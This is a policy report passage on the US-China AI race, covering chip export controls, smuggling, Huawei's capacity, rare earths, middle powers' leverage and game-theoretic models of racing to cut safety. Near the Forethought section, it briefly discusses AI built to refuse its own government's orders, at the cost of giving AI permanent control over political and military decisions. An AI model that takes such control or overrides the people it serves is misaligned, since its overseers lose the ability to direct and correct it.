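Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule against this in a notice dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here is the government's name for all AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

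The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, counted across linked data centres so that an operator cannot split a customer's work between sites to stay below it. This is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

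Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. This may be a loophole, since the same chips can train other models. An operator that used them that way would need a licence, but officials would have to find out.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls. The rule also formally repeals the worldwide rule of January 2025.

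### How Chinese companies get compute

Chinese companies have stocked up on chips ahead of new restrictions. In 2023, before the second round of controls, China's largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up a stock of processors that TSMC had made for another Chinese company. TSMC apparently did not know that the processors were for Huawei.

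Smuggling has probably added more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI drew partly on known cases of diversion and partly on evidence from sellers in China, such as contracts and photographs, and the same chips may appear in both. Customs records are a separate clue. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

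Renting compute abroad can be legal, but it is hard to distinguish from smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents Chinese companies time on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

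Chinese developers have also learned to do more with weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, so the rest spent less time waiting for data. DeepSeek published the method, so American companies can use it too.

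### Huawei's chips

Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, and about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's current B300. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, they find that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

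Huawei is trying to make up for SMIC's coarser circuits. It can make larger chips, but these cost more and have more defects. It plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do this in 2028, with denser layers. Huawei also plans to connect 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 at full speed. Chips that are far apart in Huawei's system exchange data more slowly, so the system delivers less than its chips' combined computing power.

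Memory could become an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

### National shares of compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 10 percent, depending on what they count.

| | United States | China | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% | Chip sales, company accounts, analysts' estimates |
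| Where compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Customs records and domestic production |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and exclude smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Google's chips are equivalent to about 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total. This implies a total of around 20 million, of which China's 5 percent is about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling raises China's holdings to roughly 1.7 million, or 8 to 9 percent, while the low and high estimates give about 7 and 13 percent. The gap between the table's two rows is therefore smaller than it looks.

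Another approach is to count known data centres, but this probably misses more in China. Using Epoch AI's data, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Outsiders have been able to measure Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

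The H200 is as fast as the H100 on the measure used here. If American customers bought a million H200s, the export rule would allow up to 500,000 to be sold to China. That many would increase the compute that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025 by about half.

### The case that controls lengthen the lead

Supporters of the controls can point to China's chip shortage. Chinese companies would not pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if they could get equally good ones at home. The shortage also puts China further behind. If each side can do nine times as much each year as the year before, cutting China's compute to a third adds six months to its lag.

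The main evidence against the chip controls is that China's lag behind the United States has shrunk despite them. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the United States three years or more ahead. Few people now put the lead at even one year. Chow attributes this to better algorithms and a Chinese strategy of "fast following".

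But nobody knows how large the lag would have been without controls, and the controls were weak for most of the period. China could legally buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and it could rent better chips abroad throughout. The shrinking lag therefore shows that weak controls did not stop China from catching up, but it provides much less evidence about what strict controls would do.

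### The case that controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and the money to improve. Huawei did overtake Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China after the H20 ban, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still retreating in June 2026. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports a forecast that Chinese chips will reach that 90% share.

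Market share is a poor measure of substitution, however. Suppose Nvidia supplies China with 80 units of compute and Huawei supplies 20. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei doubles its output, Huawei's share rises from 20 to 100 percent, but China has 40 units instead of 100.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, answers the critics more directly in its case against selling China the B30A, a more advanced chip that Nvidia had proposed selling there. It argues that a lack of chipmaking machines limits Huawei's output, so more customers would not help Huawei make more chips. It also expects the Chinese government to keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells, for instance by barring American chips from critical infrastructure. The argument seems right for the next few years but is less convincing over ten, because money from chip sales can pay for research into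 better machines.

How well the controls work therefore depends largely on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, they will have limited China's compute when it mattered most. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may by then have its own chipmaking machines, and the United States will have given up a large market and much of its influence over what Chinese developers use.

The controls also reduced American influence abroad. The worldwide rule angered U.S. partners, and five more countries now need permission to buy chips for their own companies. They have few alternatives for now, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, but that could change if Huawei's output grows.

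### Rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. Many countries have deposits, but China does about 90 percent of the refining and makes most of the magnets.

In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Within weeks some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines. On 9 October China also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This rule's reach closely resembled that of the American foreign direct product rule. China also said it would review exports case by case if they were used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with military uses.

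A smaller exchange followed in June 2026. On 8 June the United States added companies to its list of "Chinese Military Companies", and on 22 June China restricted exports to ten American firms. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) treats this as a limited reply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the restrictions largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports, but the ten firms included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to rebuild production in America. Like the American controls on lithography machines, these restrictions could slow a rival's attempt to become self-sufficient.

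### Controls as a bargaining chip

In April 2025 the American government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on national security grounds. It reversed the decision in July, turning a security measure into a trade concession, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the agreement with China over magnets. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and discouraged companies from buying it, so China made little use of its renewed access.

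The two governments made a clearer trade that autumn. On 30 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China issued its October rules on rare earths nine days later. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both sides suspended these measures for a year. The American suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

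Export controls must last to preserve a lead, which makes it hard to also use them as a bargaining tool that the government might lift. Switching them on and off may be worse than either keeping or dropping them. Chinese companies can stock up whenever sales are open, but they still have good reason to support Huawei because they cannot count on the next delivery. The best defence of the American approach is that getting magnets from China matters more to the United States than restricting chips, at least until it can make enough magnets itself.

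The November 2026 rule leaves room for more bargaining, because officials will judge case by case applications to supply data centres that have Chinese customers. They could approve many or few without changing the rule. Some members of Congress want to limit this freedom. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China.

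Trump has acknowledged that relations with China affect the timing of controls. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Lutnick's department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to its official notice, although it is a Commerce Department rule.

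China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Two days later Xi and Trump met warmly in Shenzhen, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. A trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get their licences, so the two governments will have to decide what to do about the truce before the rule takes full effect.

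## Countries other than the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models from 2025, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). But the United States and China need other countries' chip factories, machines, electricity and customers, and most other countries need American or Chinese models.

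Countries other than the United States and China can quickly lose access to American AI models, as they did in June 2026. The US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Middle powers such as Japan, France and Canada have the most reason to worry, because they have real influence but can't match either leader.

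### Holders of a bottleneck

The chip industry depends on Taiwan for factories, the Netherlands for lithography machines, South Korea for memory, and Japan for many of its silicon wafers and chemicals. So far these countries have mostly used their positions as the United States wanted. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China. The Dutch government would find it harder to cut off American customers, because ASML makes the light source for those machines in San Diego.

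Japan once used a bottleneck for its own purposes. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running as companies used up stocks and found other suppliers, and the South Korean government paid for domestic production. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Any country that uses a bottleneck gives its customers a reason to look for alternatives, though lithography machines would be much harder to replace than these chemicals.

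Taiwan's chip manufacturing may be the most important bottleneck, and it is slowly moving abroad. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, where TSMC is already building factories. As more of these factories open, the United States will need Taiwan less and may have less reason to defend it.

### Hosts of computing

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, energy and land but no company at the AI frontier, so they offer to house other countries' computers. Chatham House notes that the Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would use 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 the American government allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up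 to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

A country that hosts data centres can cut off their power, but it still needs American licences to get more chips. The Saudi company Humain has at least reduced its dependence on American models. In September 2026 it unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), while Saudi Arabia kept its deal for Nvidia's chips. Because the model's weights are open, nobody can withdraw a copy that Humain has already downloaded.

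Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers build secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models. Having computers abroad would also strengthen the companies' position against their own government. But the June 2026 directive depended on the user's nationality, not on where the computers were, so an American company might be unable to guarantee that access.

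### Builders of national models

Other countries build their own models, on much smaller budgets. The French company Mistral, founded in 2023, still develops models, but Brookings finds that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware, Microsoft's money and customers, and the sale of computing capacity. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. They would receive up to €10 billion of public money and, the Commission hopes, at least €20 billion from investors. Together that is about $35 billion over several years, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

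India's government set aside about $1.2 billion for AI in 2024 and used part of it to give developers cheap access to chips. One of those developers, Sarvam, released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many. South Korea has done well for its size, with consortia competing for government support. Epoch AI's list includes four South Korean models from the first half of 2026, though Brookings judges that they don't match the best American and Chinese ones.

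Japan has a narrower goal. Its Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing models for robots and factories, where American companies are less dominant. The project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than half a percent of what Nvidia makes in a year, and American export controls could still interrupt the supply. Noetra doesn't expect its robotics model until about 2030, and China already has a large lead in industrial robots.

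A national model could protect a country against another cut-off from foreign models, but it is a poor safeguard if a better model is free. Any country with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the frontier. A national model makes more sense where it matters who controls the system, as in a power grid, or where foreign models handle the local language badly.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete in adopting frontier AI instead, which fits Ding's argument. But wide adoption makes these countries more vulnerable, since a country whose hospitals and factories run on American models would suffer more if it lost access to them. Forethought argues that wide adoption also gives them an advantage, because American companies would lose more revenue by cutting off a large foreign market.

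### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain had its own leading AI developer until 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010. DeepMind kept its headquarters there and now leads development of Google's Gemini models, but most comparisons count these as American. A reader of Forethought's proposal pointed out that DeepMind is still registered in Britain, so the British government could in theory take it over. The government would probably gain little, since DeepMind depends on Google's chips and its researchers could leave.

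Canadian research shaped modern AI, but the largest developers grew abroad (Forster, *Canada's place at the AI frontier*, 2026). The Canadian government is now buying a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses and governments (Digital Journal, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026).

After losing DeepMind, Britain took on another role, bringing governments together and testing other countries' models. Aspen Digital describes Britain as a middle power with less global influence than before but "immense convening power".

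The European Union has tried to set the rules for AI through its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks. The law allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Large American companies have changed their behaviour before to keep European customers.

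But the Act exempts military uses and most research on models that are not yet on sale, the activities rival states have most reason to fear. A fixed computing threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the computing power needed to reach the threshold. The Commission can, however, add models below the threshold to the list.

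### The AI summits and the safety institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more followed:

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain |
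| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley the governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul 16 companies, among them China's Zhipu, promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or release a model that exceeded them. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the Paris declaration was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. The New Delhi declaration, which had the most signatories, dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and its commitments were voluntary.

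The summits produced one working institution. The leaders in Seoul agreed to connect their national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, and the network began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join. Britain and the United States later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and in December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

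The institutes can't stop a company from building or selling a model, but they give governments evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The British and American institutes did this when they tested Kimi K3's hacking ability.

### The United Nations and China's organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments can discuss AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules.

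China has meanwhile set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement. Twelve Asian and ten African countries joined, as did Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia and Belarus (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, but the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. In the agreement, the signatories state that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

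Many members probably joined for practical help. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, according to Prokerala's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). If the other 28 members shared all the training places equally, each would get about 36 a year. This is modest, but may still be useful to a country with few AI engineers.

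### The competition for partners

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an agreement to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing and models. By late June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined after France dropped its opposition. India has also signed, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*. Its projects include $50 million in aid for a logistics platform in Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

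Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks. It has minerals and cheap electricity, and it has attracted record Chinese investment and an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat, Dana Masalimova, told AsiaOne. The US State Department has since said that a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision for "super intelligence", meaning AI in general. A draft letter reported by Reuters in August used similar language without naming China. Brookings worries that such wording could also discourage middle powers from working together independently.

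American policy may have helped China find members for WAICO. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the United States was courting a few rich Gulf states while mostly overlooking countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya. A year later, Indonesia and Brazil were among WAICO's founders.

The United States and China are both now looking for partners in Southeast Asia. China has an AI cooperation centre for the region in Nanning and opened another in Beijing in May 2026, and its ministers have held an AI dialogue with Southeast Asian governments since 2025. Huawei promotes its cloud services in Indonesia, and Alibaba works with universities and small businesses in Malaysia. Yang (2026), in *The algorithmic sea*, sees these efforts as a way to give the region more to lose by confronting China over the South China Sea. Yang is a critic of the Chinese government, and much of this activity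 also looks like ordinary business.

The United States has the better chips and models, but Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, thinks China has the better plan for selling AI to South-east Asia's industries. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) explains why this could matter more than a technical lead. The region's governments want AI that is affordable, suits local needs and won't suddenly become unavailable. The cut-off of June 2026 probably made American companies look less reliable.

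Most of these governments want to deal with both sides. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore is considering joining WAICO, and Anthropic is opening an office there. Hass (2025) advises the region not to align exclusively with either power, since that would reduce its options and put it in more danger. Dealing with both sides is getting harder now that the American chip rule of November 2026 also restricts exports to several of these countries.

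### Wars among lesser powers

Smaller countries also spread AI by using it in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies conflicts other than direct wars between great powers, with Ukraine as its main example. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

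Drone knowledge and equipment move between countries. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. Iran has used lessons from its drones in Ukraine to improve weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that proxy wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, which suggests that drones may favour the defender. The Cold War also had dozens of proxy wars, but none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

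Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders may have avoided war by managing a high risk well. They multiply the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that pressure to escalate follows, and the chance that leaders fail to defuse it. If these are 20, 10 and 1 percent, each smaller war has a 0.02 percent chance of becoming a great-power war. If faster weapons and fake videos raised the chance that leaders fail from 1 percent to 5 percent, the risk would be 0.1 percent. Across 61 conflicts, the number active in 2024, the total risk would rise from about 1 percent to about 6 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show how the risk could change greatly even while no great-power war occurs.

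The effect on a race to AGI is less direct. A small program that recognises tanks doesn't help an army train a frontier model. But if leaders conclude from the war in Ukraine that AI decides wars, they may place more value on getting AGI first.

### Whether third countries can restrain the leaders

The more developed proposals are meant to protect middle powers rather than slow the race. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the cost of large training runs and data centres, and commit part of their public spending to buying the results. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

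Brookings takes as its model Airbus, which had a product and firm orders from its first customers. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) similarly favours partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

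Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to go much further. They have drafted a treaty whose members would restrict AI trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research with sanctions, up to complete economic isolation. It would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. Together, the EU and India would roughly meet both conditions, but both have joined Pax Silica.

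The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a partial coalition could be enough if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. The supply chain gives this idea some support, because a chip factory needs machines, wafers and chemicals together, so one irreplaceable supplier could stop production. If five countries each had such a supplier and, independently, a 10 percent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least one would resist would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

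That country would also face the retaliation alone. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence, and Brookings expects Washington could also threaten their supply of advanced chips and their cloud contracts. This is probably the greatest limit on the middle powers' leverage.

An embargo would also work slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. If new chips and better algorithms together let a developer do nine times as much each year, and better algorithms alone let it do three times as much, then losing access to new chips would make a year's progress take two years. The embargo would hurt the United States more than China, which already gets few advanced foreign chips. An American government that believed it was in a race would be very unlikely to accept that.

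Forethought proposes that middle powers use the same leverage to bargain for access to frontier AI. They would keep supplying the United States with chips and diplomatic support, but threaten to supply China if the United States cut off their access. They might also demand the ability to disable American data centres, and AI designed to refuse orders to attack their countries. Forethought admits that making such a refusal truly binding would require the United States to give AI permanent control over political and military decisions, and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

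Supplying China would also help it catch up with the United States, which might make both countries race harder. Forethought lists war and extreme competition among the dangers of a world with more strong powers, although it thinks those powers could also press the two leaders to slow down.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives third countries a smaller role. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Third countries are better placed to help check that the two leaders are keeping an existing agreement than to force them to stop, because they make the chips, host some of the data centres and have institutes that can test models.

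## Models in which rivals give up safety for speed

When a rival is only months behind, a government or its leading company may be tempted to skip tests that would delay the next AI system. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this temptation, and not all of them imply that a shorter lead makes a race more dangerous.

### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work starts from. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

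Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

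A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 1 equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save ten months, a lead of 0.3 equals three months.

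### When rivals know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win with a safety just below *s* − Δ. The follower then gets about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI works safely. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

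*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety no higher than its lead divided by the enmity.

With an enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, if the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the follower, and losing only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The follower would then need a safety below 0.2 to win, and since losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, it would gain nothing by winning. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to about 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent.

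| Leader's safety | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Enmity 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Enmity 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the follower never wins, but its willingness to take risks forces the leader to take them too. The follower sets its safety at 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is the enmity between them. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2. Their scores are then level, so the leader could not add any precautions without losing.

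### When capabilities are secret

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that because nobody can tell which approach to AI will work.

A team that knows nothing has to weigh two effects of cutting its safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and a win is worth *se* more than a loss. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance at

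*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), where *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams and *s* can't exceed 1. The least capable teams therefore take the biggest risks. With two teams and an enmity of 0.6, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.125.

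The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.6:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 58% | 21% | 75% | 51% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 27% | 72% | 51% |

In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that might be well ahead is reluctant to give up safety for speed, because it may already be winning. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close, it has a reason to take that risk.

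Teams knowing everyone's capability can be safer or more dangerous than each knowing only its own, depending on *μ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If capabilities are secret, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. If capabilities are public, even a strong leader becomes reckless when one rival is close behind. As *μ* grows, races between two weak teams become rare more quickly than races between two evenly matched ones, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy.

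The United States and China can already see from public rankings roughly how close their rival is. Hiding these results might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, which complicates the case for more openness between the two countries. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table. The best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability, with the average gap between them falling from a third of *μ* to a sixth. Adding teams reduces the risk only if each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at *μ* = 5, having five teams instead of two cuts the risk from 3.4 to 2.4 percent, because the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

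### Luck, and losers who are still dangerous

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two countries have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A country whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 62 percent if it is 5 and 99 percent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

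Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, countries that know they are close in capability have little to gain from cutting corners, and those that know they are far apart compete less.

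Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more about what a bomb would require. The United States tested one in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AGI follows the same pattern, the pressure to give up safety for speed will be greatest near the end, when the rivals know what remains to be done.

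Their other historical examples are less convincing. They count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a race in which the follower was close to a capable leader and took few risks. But South Africa built only six bombs, far fewer than the United States or the Soviet Union had.

More importantly, Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser to cause a disaster too. In the 2013 model only the winner can, but a country that is about to lose may also test dangerous systems. Their model therefore lets the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Each country then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. For two countries that know nothing about either side's capability, with an enmity of 0.6, a *μ* of 1 and no luck, the risk of disaster rises from 17 percent to 42 percent when both countries' precautions count equally.

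### Followers who might deploy first

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two countries that can delay deployment. Each country has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up a level as time passes. In every period, a country can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster. A country that reaches level 3 can deploy safely.

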